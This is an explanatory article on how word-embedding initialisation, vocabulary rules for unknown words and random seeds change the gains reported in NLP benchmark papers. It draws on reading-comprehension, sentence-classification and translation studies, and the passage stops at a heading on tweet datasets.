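# How small design choices such as word-embedding initialisation change reported machine-learning gains

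## How a text model starts, and what counts as a gain

Machine-learning papers usually report progress as a gain, which is a new method's score minus an older method's score on the same benchmark (a shared set of test examples with known answers). A gain depends on the new method but also on design choices, meaning every decision in building, training or scoring a model other than the method being tested. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, ran an experiment much like one Lipton had run with Aditya Siddhant, and at first got very different results. Much of the difference arose because they had started their models from a set of word vectors called word2vec instead of one called GloVe.

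### From words to an answer

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a text model first has to turn words into numbers. The classic design uses a lookup table. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes a network in which every word in a fixed dictionary has an index that picks out one column of a matrix. That column, called the word's vector or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents the word in the rest of the model. The tables are large. In *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks*, Kocmi and Bojar (2017) used 50,000 words with 300 numbers each, or 15 million numbers in the table alone.

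*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) describes a small sentence classifier that makes the remaining steps easy to follow. Suppose the model must decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. It looks up each word's vector and lays the vectors side by side in sentence order. A filter, which is a set of learned weights, then slides along the sentence. At each position it multiplies the vectors of, say, three neighbouring words by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This gives one number per position, and the model keeps only the largest for each filter. Kim used 100 filters for windows of three words, 100 for four and 100 for five, so a sentence of any length becomes 300 numbers. An output layer converts these into a probability for each label.

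Training begins with a value for every weight, and these starting values are called the initialisation. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to make the correct labels more probable. The vectors in the word table are fine-tuned if training changes them along with the other weights, and frozen if it doesn't.

### What fills the table

The simplest way to fill an embedding table is with random numbers, but researchers still have to choose how widely those numbers vary. Kocmi and Bojar drew them from normal distributions with different standard deviations and trained models for four tasks. With standard deviations of 0.1 or less, the results hardly differed, and a table full of zeros did about as well. With a standard deviation of 10, accuracy at lemmatisation (finding a word's dictionary form) dropped from about 96% to 48.4%.

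Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so the model has to learn from the labelled examples alone that *terrible* and *horrible* are similar. Labelled examples are scarce. Kim's film-review dataset has 10,662 sentences and a vocabulary of 18,765 words. The alternative is to start with vectors already learned from a large collection of unlabelled text. Kim compared the two on the film reviews, using the same network. Accuracy was 76.1% with random vectors that were fine-tuned, 81.0% with frozen word2vec vectors, and 81.5% with fine-tuned word2vec vectors. Kim had expected an improvement, but not such a large one.

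Word2vec, which a group at Google published in 2013, learns its vectors by prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two versions: continuous bag-of-words predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Done in full, each prediction requires a probability for every word in a vocabulary that can run to millions. A follow-up by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore swapped in an easier task for skip-gram, called negative sampling. Every word *w* has a main vector v(w) and a second vector u(w) for its role as a neighbour. When *Paris* turns up near *France*, training raises the dot product of v(France) and u(Paris), a number that is large when two vectors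 point the same way. It also draws a few random words and lowers their dot products with v(France). For a word *w*, a real neighbour *o* and random words *n*, training maximises

log σ(v(w) · u(o)) + Σₙ log σ(−v(w) · u(n)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. Some smaller decisions sit inside this recipe. The random words come up in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, for example, because that worked better than plain frequency.

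GloVe, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counts first and fits vectors afterwards. A program goes through the text and records how often word *j* appears near word *i*, typically within ten words on either side, with distant neighbours counting for less. Call that count X(i, j). The motivation is that ratios of such counts carry meaning. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, *gas* was about a twelfth as likely, and *water*, which goes with both, came out at 1.36. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so GloVe looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the logarithms of the counts. It minimises

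Σ f(X(i, j)) · (v(i) · u(j) + b(i) + b′(j) − log X(i, j))²

over all pairs that occur together. The b terms are constants, one for each word in each role, and they absorb how common the word is. The weight f grows with the count up to 100 and then stays at 1, which keeps rare, noisy pairs from mattering much and very common ones from swamping the rest. The finished vector for a word is the sum of its v and its u.

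The names "word2vec" and "GloVe" also refer to downloadable files of word vectors, which differ in far more than the learning method. The word2vec file that Kim used was trained with the bag-of-words version of the method on 100 billion words of Google News. GloVe has several files, including one trained on 6 billion tokens of lowercased Wikipedia and newswire text and another trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages with capitals kept. Kim also tried an older set of vectors trained on Wikipedia and found that word2vec worked far better, but could not tell whether the method or the training text explained the difference.

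Changing the text used to train word vectors can be enough to change a model's score. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because nobody had carefully documented the exact data and preprocessing behind the 2014 vectors. They tested the old and new vectors in the same system for finding names in news articles from 2023. With vectors of 50 numbers, the F1 score, which balances missed names against false ones, rose from 82.1 with the old vectors to 84.6 with the new. With vectors of 300 numbers, the difference was only 0.4.

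Most current text systems no longer use this design. They split words into subword tokens, so a rare word is represented by a few familiar pieces instead of having no vector. FastText, an extension of word2vec, was a partial step towards this. It builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for the letter sequences inside it (O'Connor, 2025, *Word Embeddings (more)*). Current systems also start from a whole pretrained network, with its own training text and its own way of splitting words. In such a network, a token's representation changes with the sentence around it. Fixed word vectors are still used mainly where data or computing power is limited, or where researchers want a model they can inspect.

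### The same model, run twice

Even when the starting word embeddings are fixed, a model's score can vary from run to run. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, identify three sources of randomness in training Kim's model: the network's random starting weights, dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of the network), and the random batches into which the training examples are divided. A program generates all these random draws from a number called the random seed, so changing the seed changes the run without changing the method.

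Zhang and Wallace measured the effect with repeated tenfold cross-validation. In each round they split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out a different part for testing, and averaged the ten scores. Every round used the same splits. On the film reviews, with fine-tuned word2vec vectors, the averages ranged from 80.69% to 81.56%. On a dataset of ironic and non-ironic Reddit sentences, scored by a different measure, the averages ranged from 65.60 to 69.00. Since each figure is an average over ten models, single runs would vary more.

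To limit the effect of chance, Kim gave every variant of the network the same data splits, starting weights and random vectors for words missing from the word2vec file. This makes the variants easier to compare, but the comparison uses only one set of random values, and another set might have given a somewhat different gap between them.

### The gain as a function of everything else

Let S(m, c) be the score of method *m* on a benchmark, averaged over seeds, where *c* stands for all the other design choices: word vectors, preprocessing, learning rate, software version and so on. The gain is

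D(c) = S(new, c) − S(old, c).

The notation mainly serves as a reminder of *c*. A typical paper measures D at a single setting of *c*, often with few seeds, and readers tend to treat the result as a fact about the two methods. How far that is justified depends on how the design choices affect the comparison.

Some choices raise both methods' scores equally. Better word vectors might add two points to both the old method and the new one, leaving the difference between them, D, unchanged. Such a choice is harmless within one paper, but it can mislead a reader who compares the old method's score from one paper with the new method's score from another.

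Other choices interact with the method and so change D itself. For instance, a new method might work mainly by supplying information about rare words. It would then improve a model that starts from random vectors much more than one whose vectors already contain that information. Both results would be correct, but readers of a paper that reports only one would not know about the other.

Confounding is a fault in a comparison that runs the old method with one setting and the new method with another. The reported number is then S(new, c₁) − S(old, c₂), which is not D at any setting because it mixes the effect of the method with the effect of switching from c₂ to c₁.

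An invented example with two methods and two sets of vectors shows how far these readings can diverge.

| Starting vectors | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 70 | 71.5 | +1.5 |
| word2vec | 68 | 67.5 | −0.5 |

A team that uses GloVe throughout reports a gain of 1.5 points, while a team that uses word2vec throughout reports a loss of half a point. Neither has made a mistake, because the new method's effect depends on the vectors. The size of this interaction is the difference between the two gains, 2 points. If the new method had scored 69.5 with word2vec, the gain would have been 1.5 in both rows and there would have been no interaction, even though each method would still have scored 2 points lower with word2vec than with GloVe.

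Now suppose a third team runs the new method with GloVe and compares the result with the old method's score, copied from a paper that used word2vec. The team reports a gain of 71.5 − 68 = 3.5 points, more than twice the largest gain anyone could get from a matched comparison. How much of the 3.5 is due to the method depends on which change is made first. Changing the vectors first adds 2 points, and then changing the method adds 1.5. Changing the method first lowers the score by 0.5, and then changing the vectors adds 4. Comparing the new method with word2vec against the old method with GloVe would give −2.5.

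Published comparisons have the same structure. On the film reviews, Kim compared the network's 81.5% with 79.4% for an earlier classifier by Sida Wang and Christopher Manning that uses single words and word pairs, a lead of 2.1 points. With random starting vectors, the same network scored 76.1% and would have trailed by 3.3 points. The lead therefore depended on both the network and the vectors pretrained on 100 billion words of Google News, and Kim's conclusion gave the vectors much of the credit. Three years earlier, Collobert and colleagues had made a similar point, that the quality of two systems can't be judged by comparing their scores if they learned from different labelled data.

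By 2014 the evidence seemed to show that methods such as word2vec beat older techniques, which build word representations directly from co-occurrence counts. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), Levy, Goldberg and Dagan traced much of that advantage to settings bundled with the newer methods. The original papers mentioned some of these settings only in passing, and some papers omitted one, the varying size of the context window, even though it was part of the standard code. Another was the power of 3/4 in word2vec's random draws. When Levy and colleagues added the same adjustment to a counting method, its scores rose by more than 3 points per task on average.

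Comparisons of GloVe and word2vec followed the same pattern. Pennington and colleagues tried to make their comparison fair by giving both methods the same text, vocabulary, vector length, window size and training time. GloVe consistently did better on word analogies. However, they left the remaining settings at their default values, and acknowledged that a more thorough analysis should not do so. Levy and colleagues tuned a similar set of options for both methods and for two counting methods, and found mostly small or local differences and no overall winner.

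## Starting vectors and unknown words in reading comprehension

Levy and colleagues judged word vectors by tests of word similarity and analogy, but researchers mostly use the vectors inside a larger model and report that model's score. In *A Comparative Study of Word Embeddings for Reading Comprehension*, Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2017) took two published question-answering models and varied the word vectors used at the start of training and the treatment of out-of-vocabulary words, meaning words for which the model has no vector of its own. Most papers on the task treated both choices as routine, but either could change accuracy by more than a typical new model design did. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, put the lead of the newest models over an earlier one at 1 to 2 points on the Children's Book Test, one of the benchmarks Dhingra, Liu and colleagues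 used.

### Filling in a missing name

In this kind of reading comprehension, a program gets a passage and a sentence with one word missing, and has to pick the word from a list of candidates. Dhingra and colleagues used two datasets in which the missing word is a name.

In *Who did What*, Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) built the Who-Did-What dataset from newswire articles. For each question, they deleted a person's name from the opening sentence of one article and used a separate article on the same events as the passage. In one example, Tottenham's manager hints that he will let [blank] leave if "the Bulgaria striker" is unhappy. The candidates are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, and the passage mentions that reports linking Berbatov with a move had affected his performances. Questions have two to five candidates. Onishi and colleagues removed about half of their questions so that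 simple methods, such as picking the person the passage mentions most often, would do little better than guessing, which gets 32%. Two people who tried a sample of 100 questions got 84%. The dataset has 127,786 training questions and 10,000 test questions.

*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test. Each passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the model fills a gap in the 21st by choosing from ten candidates, so guessing gets 10%. In one passage, Mr Baxter warns Esther, a new teacher, that Mr Cropper opposes female teachers and will make trouble for her. She then meets Cropper, who is charming. In the next sentence she thinks that Mr ___ had exaggerated a little, and the answer is Baxter. Dhingra and colleagues used only the questions whose answer is a named entity, 108,719 for training and 2,500 for testing.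 Hill and colleagues took the training questions from 98 books and the test questions from five others, so a test story can contain many character names that did not appear in training.

### How the two models choose

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built the simpler model, the Stanford Attentive Reader. It looks up a vector for each word and feeds the vectors to a recurrent network, which works through a text one word at a time and carries a running summary along. One such network goes through the passage forwards and another backwards. Joining their outputs at word *i* gives p(i), a vector for that word in its context. The question goes through a similar pair of networks and comes out as a single vector q. The model then gives each passage word a weight, and averages:

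a(i) ∝ exp(q · W p(i)),  o = Σ a(i) p(i),

where W is a learned matrix and the weights add up to 1. The vector o is a summary of the parts of the passage that bear on the question.

The original model used a separate table, with an entry for each possible answer, to choose an answer from o. This worked on the news data that Chen and colleagues designed the model for, because numbered markers replaced all the names. With real names the table would become very large, so Dhingra and colleagues instead used the last step from *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016). Each position i in the passage gets a probability proportional to exp(p(i) · o), and a candidate's score is the sum of the probabilities at every position where it occurs.

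The more elaborate model is the Gated-Attention Reader, from Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*. It goes over the passage three times. On each pass, recurrent networks produce a vector d(i) for every passage word and another for every question word. For each passage word, the model forms r(i), an average of the question vectors that gives most weight to those with a high dot product with d(i). It then multiplies the two vectors number by number,

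x(i) = d(i) ⊙ r(i),

and passes the results on to the next round. Parts of d(i) that match the question get stronger and other parts fade. At the end, the model compares each passage word with the question's vector at the gap and adds up the probabilities for each candidate as before. The multiplication was worth a few points by itself: when Dhingra and colleagues replaced it with addition, accuracy on Who-Did-What fell from 68.0% to 64.5%.

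In the 2017 study, both models received the same extra input, a marker on each passage word that also occurs in the question. Adding this marker to the Gated-Attention Reader had raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 71.2% on Who-Did-What and from 71.4% to 74.9% on the children's books. Giving it to only one of the models would have skewed the comparison by about three points.

### The same models with different starting vectors

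Dhingra and colleagues started the models from random vectors, from the released GloVe and word2vec vectors, and from vectors they trained themselves with both methods on three smaller or more specialised corpora. The largest of these corpora was BookTest, which Bajgar and colleagues built in the same way as the Children's Book Test but from thousands of books.

| Training text for the vectors | Kind of text | Tokens | Distinct words |
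|---|---|---|---|
| Released GloVe file | Wikipedia and newswire | 6 billion | 400,000 |
| Released word2vec file | Google News | 100 billion | 3 million |
| Who-Did-What | News | 50 million | 91,000 |
| BookTest | Fiction | 8 billion | 1.2 million |
| Children's Book Test | Fiction | 50 million | 48,000 |

Starting with word vectors trained on a suitable text raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points over starting with random ones. Poorly chosen vectors could do worse than random ones, as word2vec vectors trained on the Children's Book Test did. GloVe outperformed word2vec whenever both were trained on the same text, and the released GloVe vectors with 100 numbers per word performed best for both models on both datasets.

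The released word2vec vectors have 300 numbers each, so Dhingra and colleagues checked whether length explained their worse results. Longer GloVe vectors did worse than short ones, probably because they made overfitting easier, but 300-number GloVe vectors still did better than word2vec. This leaves the difference in training text as the remaining explanation.

Capital letters are another possible cause. The word2vec file has separate vectors for capitalised and lowercase forms. Dhingra and colleagues converted all words to lowercase and, where the file had both forms, kept the lowercase vector. Jack Straw, the British politician, is a candidate answer to one of the Who-Did-What questions, and under this rule his surname would start from the vector for *straw*. GloVe's file comes from lowercased text, so its vector for *straw* reflects at least some uses of the surname. This difference could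 matter on a task where every answer is a name, but Dhingra and colleagues did not measure its effect.

Each score is an average over only two runs with different random seeds. Kadlec and colleagues trained many copies of a similar model and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.5 points across copies, depending on the setting. If the models here varied as much, the difference between two averages of two runs would have a standard error of that same size. A gain of 6 points would still stand out, but one of 3 points might not. This comparison is rough because Kadlec and colleagues trained without dropout, which both models here used. The same pattern appeared with both models and on both datasets, which makes the overall evidence stronger than any single pair of scores, but small differences between two good sets of vectors are much less certain.

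GloVe's advantage over word2vec also depends on settings. Dhingra and colleagues left nearly all settings at their defaults because training one reading model took from several hours to several days, and tuning the vectors for each model would have taken too long. They cited Levy and colleagues in declining to call GloVe the better method, and recommended it only for people who use the software with its default settings or the released files unchanged. The recommendation applies to models of that period, which learned everything except the word vectors from the labelled questions.

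Their word2vec settings were probably not its best. They used hierarchical softmax, which predicts a word through a series of two-way choices down a tree, although Pennington and colleagues had noted that negative sampling typically works better. They also applied only a mild form of subsampling, in which word2vec skips some occurrences of very common words. The chance of skipping an occurrence of word *w* is

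1 − √(t / f(w)),

where f(w) is the word's share of the text and *t* is a threshold. Mikolov and colleagues typically used a threshold of around 0.00001, while Dhingra and colleagues used 0.001. For a word that makes up 5% of the text, the lower threshold keeps about 1.4% of its occurrences and the higher one about 14%. This can matter a great deal with hierarchical softmax. In one of Mikolov and colleagues' tests, on analogies between phrases, it scored 19% without subsampling and 47% with the lower threshold.

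Researchers must also decide whether to freeze the starting vectors or fine-tune them, and the better choice can depend on the dataset. Dhingra and colleagues (2016) got better results from frozen GloVe vectors than from fine-tuned ones on Who-Did-What (68.0% against 67.0%) and on the children's books (71.4% against 70.1%). On a collection of *Daily Mail* articles with 879,450 training questions, fine-tuning did better (80.9% against 79.6%). They suggested that freezing helps on small datasets because it prevents overfitting.

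### Which model looks better

The 2017 paper opens by warning that comparing models without holding their starting vectors fixed can change which one appears better. It shows the accuracy of two models on Who-Did-What with two sets of starting vectors, one from BookTest and one from Wikipedia and newswire. The results appear in a bar chart without the underlying numbers, so the exact size of the reversal is unclear.

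The problem here is that the effect of the starting vectors is confounded with the effect of the model. The study by Dhingra and colleagues shows little sign that the vectors' effect depends on the model, and they describe their results as consistent across the two models.

When Onishi and colleagues released the Who-Did-What dataset, they reported 64% for the Stanford reader and 57% for an early version of the Gated-Attention Reader. On a dataset of CNN articles, the Stanford reader had scored slightly lower than the Gated-Attention Reader, 73% against 74%. Onishi and colleagues attributed the reversal to how they had filtered their questions. The Gated-Attention Reader adds up probabilities over every mention of a name and so favours names that occur often, and the filtering was designed to make this bias useless.

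The vectors suggest a further reason. Chen and colleagues' system starts from GloVe, whereas the early Gated-Attention Reader started from vectors trained on the benchmark's own text. The later version switched to GloVe and made two changes to the network, and it reached 68.0%. Dhingra and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time:

| Version of the Gated-Attention Reader | Accuracy on Who-Did-What |
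|---|---|
| Full later version | 68.0% |
| Without vectors built from a word's letters | 66.9% |
| Without a separate question average for each passage word | 65.0% |
| With vectors from the benchmark's own text instead of GloVe | 62.5% |

Changing the vectors lowered the score by 5.5 points, nearly twice as much as removing the new attention step. With GloVe, the Gated-Attention Reader beats the Stanford reader's 64% by 4 points, but with the other vectors the same network trails it by 1.5 on the same filtered questions. However, the two models got slightly different input, because Onishi and colleagues replaced names with numbered markers for the Stanford reader. Dhingra and colleagues also reported their best single model rather than an average over runs.

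Other comparisons from 2016 had the same weakness. Kadlec and colleagues used random starting vectors to keep their training comparable with the earliest work on the task, and scored 69.5% on the CNN articles. Their results table also lists 72.4% for the Stanford reader, which started from GloVe. The 2.9-point difference is roughly as much as good starting vectors can add, at least on the datasets that Dhingra and colleagues tested.

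Some researchers flagged the issue at the time. Sordoni, Bachman and Bengio (2016), in *Iterative Alternating Neural Attention for Machine Reading*, beat the Stanford reader by 0.9 points on the same articles and cautioned that the Stanford reader's GloVe vectors might be affecting the comparison. *Consensus Attention-based Neural Networks for Chinese Reading Comprehension* (2016) describes a model that trailed the Stanford reader by 2.4 points, and also mentions that reader's use of GloVe. Neither caveat includes the size of the effect, and measuring it requires a run with matched vectors.

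### Why news beat fiction on children's books

Word vectors trained on news did at least as well as those trained on fiction on both datasets, even though one would expect fiction to work best for questions about stories. On the children's books, vectors from the 50 million tokens of news in Who-Did-What gave significantly better results than vectors from the 50 million tokens of the Children's Book Test in three out of four cases (two models with two methods each). They also beat vectors from the 8 billion tokens of BookTest in one case and roughly matched them in the others.

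Dhingra and colleagues suspected stopwords, the very common words such as *the* and *of*. Stopwords make up 54% of the news text in Who-Did-What and 68% of the fiction in BookTest. Both GloVe and word2vec learn a word's vector from its neighbours, and nearly every word has *the* somewhere nearby, so stopwords reveal little about the meaning of the words around them. They trained their vectors on the ten words either side of each word. At these rates, those 20 neighbours would include about nine informative words in Who-Did-What and about six in BookTest.

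They tested the idea by changing how they trained vectors on BookTest. Removing some stopwords improved accuracy on the children's books, as did widening the window to bring in more informative neighbours, but both helped only up to a point. With the right settings, the fiction vectors did about as well as the released GloVe file, so much of the apparent advantage of news depended on the default settings.

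The result slightly overstates how well the tuned vectors perform, because the paper plots test accuracy for each setting, and choosing the best setting from that plot favours those that scored well partly by chance. Dhingra and colleagues also said that the benefit of removing stopwords needed checking on other tasks.

Repetition may be part of the explanation too. Fifty million tokens from 98 children's books is about 500,000 per book, far more than a children's book contains. The total is so high because neighbouring questions share most of their 20-sentence passages, so the same sentences are counted many times. BookTest has the same structure, with 7.9 billion tokens from at most about 14,000 books. Who-Did-What probably has more variety for its size, since Onishi and colleagues removed questions that closely resembled one another. Repetition could help explain why news did better when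 the token counts were equal, but not why BookTest caught up after a change of settings, since that change added no new text.

### Names without a vector

The second experiment concerns words that are missing from the model's table. Before training, a developer has to decide on a vocabulary V, the set of words that get their own vectors. All other words share a single "unknown" vector. Let T be the set of words in the training data, E the words in the test data, and G the words in the GloVe file. Let Tₙ be the words that occur more than *n* times in the training data. Dhingra and colleagues compared three rules:

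- V = Tₙ
- V = Tₙ ∪ G
- V = Tₙ ∪ E ∪ G

The most common rule by far was V = Tₙ, typically with *n* between 5 and 10. Words in Tₙ start from their GloVe vectors if they have them and from random vectors otherwise.

In the story about Esther, if neither *Cropper* nor *Baxter* occurs in any training book, both names get the shared vector under V = Tₙ, even if the GloVe file has a separate one for each. Other rare words in the story may get it too. The model then has to work out which man exaggerated from a passage in which both men have, in effect, the same name. It can still use the words around each mention, but it can't tell from the names themselves that Mr Cropper in one sentence is the same man as Mr Cropper in another.

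Under V = Tₙ ∪ G, *Cropper* gets its GloVe vector if there is one, which makes the two men distinguishable. Otherwise, it gets the shared vector.

Adding E solves that remaining problem. A name that is in neither the training data nor the GloVe file gets its own random vector, which stays the same wherever the name occurs. The vector contains no information about what the name means, but it lets the model recognise the same name in two places, and both models rely heavily on matching words in the passage with words in the question. Although the formula includes E, nobody has to look at the test data in advance, because the program can draw a random vector whenever a new word turns up.

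Dhingra and colleagues tried the three rules with several values of *n*, using the Gated-Attention Reader and the released GloVe vectors. The gap between the best and worst settings was 3 points on Who-Did-What and 11 points on the children's books. The common rule, V = Tₙ, did poorly, and got worse as *n* rose and more words lost their own vectors. The other two rules were about equal on Who-Did-What, but giving every unknown word its own random vector worked better on the children's books.

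The difference between the datasets arises because about 20% of the test answers in the children's books never occur in the training data, compared with about 1.5% in Who-Did-What. The same public figures recur across news stories, while each novel has its own characters. GloVe covers only some of the new names. About 10% of the answers in the children's books are in neither the training data nor GloVe, compared with less than 1% for Who-Did-What. This is why a GloVe vector is nearly always enough for the news questions, while random vectors still help with the stories. Using a looser count, Sordoni and colleagues had found that 29.6% of the test answers in the children's books had never been the answer to a training question, though some of those names would have occurred in training passages.

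Using two seeds is less of a concern here than in the first experiment. Even at the top of the range that Kadlec and colleagues reported, the 11-point gap would be more than four standard errors, although comparing the best and worst of many settings exaggerates it somewhat. The 3-point gap on Who-Did-What is less certain. Bajgar and colleagues provide some independent support for using random vectors. Their model kept only the 200,000 most frequent words and assigned each unknown word in a question to one of 1,000 random vectors. They found that leaving those vectors untrained improved performance significantly, but gave no figure.

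The gap on the children's books is large by the standards of the field. Among single models with the standard training data, the best Gated-Attention Reader scored 74.9% on these questions, 6.3 points more than Kadlec and colleagues' reader, and several new architectures had appeared between the two. The worst setting in the experiment is extreme, but the published models did differ in how they treated unknown words. Chen and colleagues kept the 50,000 most frequent words and gave all the rest a shared vector. That probably did little harm on their own data, where the markers that replaced names were part of the vocabulary. Kadlec and colleagues gave every word in the training, validation and test data its own vector. A researcher who applied Chen and colleagues' rule to the children's books and compared the result with Kadlec and colleagues' score would have been comparing treatments of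 unknown names as well as models.

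## When the choice of word vectors matters

In reading comprehension, the starting vectors and the treatment of unknown words could each change accuracy by several points, but on other tasks the same choices have little effect. In Kocmi and Bojar's experiments on four tasks, pretrained vectors improved the final scores slightly or not at all. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of the Downstream Reliability of Pre-Trained Word Embeddings* (Rios and Lwowski, 2020) compared 17 sets of vectors on offensive tweets and found gaps of up to 17 points between the best and worst sets. The size of the effect depends mostly on how much labelled data a model has, whether training can change the vectors, how large their values are, and how many of the task's words they cover.

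### Millions of training sentences

Kocmi and Bojar's tasks were translation from English to Czech, language modelling (predicting the next word), part-of-speech tagging and lemmatisation. The first two tasks had 25 million training sentences, and the others had 3 million. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

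| Starting vectors | Translation (BLEU) | Language model (perplexity) | Tagging | Lemmatisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, standard deviation 0.01 | 11.77 | 56.37 | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| GloVe | 11.90 | 55.56 | 90.6% | 95.5% |
| word2vec | 12.37 | 54.43 | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| Taken from a model already trained on the task | 12.61 | 54.56 | 91.1% | 95.9% |

A translation run took a week, and Kocmi and Bojar seem to have trained one model per setting. For translation and language modelling, they averaged the scores from five successive checks of the same run, which smooths out fluctuations within the run but not differences between seeds. The word2vec advantage in translation may well be real, but a difference of a tenth of a point in tagging is too small to interpret.

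On Kim's much smaller film-review dataset, by contrast, word2vec vectors beat random ones by more than 5 points. A plausible reason is that many words appear only once or twice in such a small dataset, while millions of sentences give a model enough examples to learn good vectors itself. But the two experiments also differ in task and network, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data size. Zhang and Wallace suggested that learning vectors from scratch may be best when training data is plentiful, but they worked with small datasets and didn't test this.

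Pretrained vectors also made more difference early in training. The translation model needed 6.9 million examples to reach 10 BLEU with word2vec and 9.8 million with the random vectors in the table. The language model reached a perplexity of 60 after 7.9 million examples with word2vec and 12 million with the random ones. A team that stopped training after 7 million examples would therefore have reported a larger benefit from pretraining than Kocmi and Bojar did. But in lemmatisation, the only task with a convolutional network, some random schemes reached 94% after half a million sentences, while word2vec took 1.2 million.

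### What fine-tuning can make up for

A model can only learn better word vectors if training is allowed to change them. Muthupari, Halder and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics*, using thematic fit, which is how well a word suits a role in an event. A knife is a likely instrument for cutting a cake, scissors are possible, and a brick is not. They extracted events from ordinary text, recording who did what to whom and with what, and trained a network to predict a missing word or role. They then checked whether its scores for how well words fit roles agreed with people's ratings.

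The comparison used about 2 million training examples, with five runs per setting. The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings of 720 verb-object pairs.

| Starting vectors | During training | Role accuracy | Agreement with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fine-tuned | 96.7% | 0.44 |
| GloVe | Fine-tuned | 96.7% | 0.45 |
| Random | Frozen | 66.1% | 0.28 |
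| GloVe | Frozen | 95.1% | 0.43 |

GloVe vectors improved role accuracy by 29 points over random vectors when the vectors were frozen, but gave no gain when they were fine-tuned. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could conclude that pretrained vectors are indispensable for the task or that they are useless, depending on which one it reported.

Fine-tuning may also erase useful information from the word vectors. On ratings of instruments, such as the knife, frozen GloVe vectors reached a correlation of 0.34, fine-tuned GloVe vectors 0.29 and fine-tuned random vectors 0.23. The network never trained on these ratings, so its training would not prevent the loss of information needed to predict them. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two GloVe results overlap, so the difference is only weak evidence of such a loss.

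In Kocmi and Bojar's experiments, the best scale for random vectors also depended on whether training could change them. For tagging with fine-tuning, a standard deviation of 0.01 gave 90.8% and a standard deviation of 1 gave 87.9%. With frozen vectors, the smaller standard deviation gave 63.2% and the larger one 87.1%. Frozen random vectors can only serve as labels that tell words apart, and the rest of the network has to learn what each label means. This is probably easier when the labels are far apart. Vectors that training can change need to move to useful positions, and large random values make this harder.

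Kocmi and Bojar suggested that a network which can't easily reorganise its word vectors stores what it learns in later layers. They tested the fine-tuned vectors from their lemmatisation models on grammatical analogies, such as *car* is to *cars* as *apple* is to *apples*. Vectors initialised with a standard deviation of 0.01 solved 32.7% of the analogies, while those initialised at 0.1 solved 0.8%. Yet the two models scored almost the same on lemmatisation, at 95.9% and 95.7%, so the model initialised at 0.1 had evidently learned the task without storing these relations in its word vectors.

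At a standard deviation of 10, the reported lemmatisation scores are 48.4% with fine-tuning and 85.5% with frozen vectors, while those for tagging are 85.2% and 47.3%. Two of these numbers have probably been swapped, so the drop to 48% with fine-tuning may belong to tagging.

### Word2vec or GloVe

Most researchers who use pretrained vectors choose between two good files, and that choice usually matters less than the choice between random and pretrained vectors. Zhang and Wallace ran Kim's classifier on nine datasets with the Google News word2vec file and with a larger GloVe file trained on web text, fine-tuning both. Word2vec did better on four datasets and GloVe on five, and the average difference was about 0.1 points.

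Some of the differences on individual datasets were larger than noise. Word2vec led by 1.4 points on a five-way sentiment task and by 1.2 points on classifying questions, and GloVe led by 0.4 points on separating subjective from objective sentences. In all three cases, the ranges of the repeated cross-validation averages did not overlap. Switching from GloVe to word2vec could therefore add more than a point to the result of a paper that tested only on the question dataset, but it would lower the result of a paper on subjectivity. Joining each word's two vectors into a single vector of 600 numbers did not reliably help. Widening the network's filters from one word to seven raised accuracy on the film reviews from 77.9% to 81.7%, a far larger effect than the choice between word2vec and GloVe.

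Levy and colleagues compared four methods of producing word vectors. They produced 672 sets of vectors from the same 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and scored them on six word-similarity tests and two analogy tests. No method was best overall, but choosing the best settings for each method and test, instead of switching all the optional features off, raised scores by more than 6 points on average and by up to 15.7. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Levy and colleagues picked the settings on the test data. When they picked the settings on one half of each test and scored on the other, scores fell by only about 1 point.

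The settings also changed which method scored higher. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, a counting method scored 0.422 and skip-gram 0.401 with all the settings switched off. With word2vec's recommended settings applied to both, skip-gram scored 0.423 and the counting method 0.402. On three of the six similarity tests, tuning the settings helped more than training on a corpus seven times as large.

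In the tuned comparison, skip-gram beat GloVe on all eight tests when each used the better of two methods for solving analogies. Pennington and colleagues had reported the opposite. Levy and colleagues gave several reasons for the disagreement, including that they had also let skip-gram add its two vectors for each word, as GloVe does. These tests use the vectors directly, with no labelled training afterwards. A classifier that fine-tunes its vectors could make up for some of these differences, so a 6-point difference on a similarity test need not mean a 6-point difference on a task.

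### Seventeen sets of vectors on three kinds of tweet

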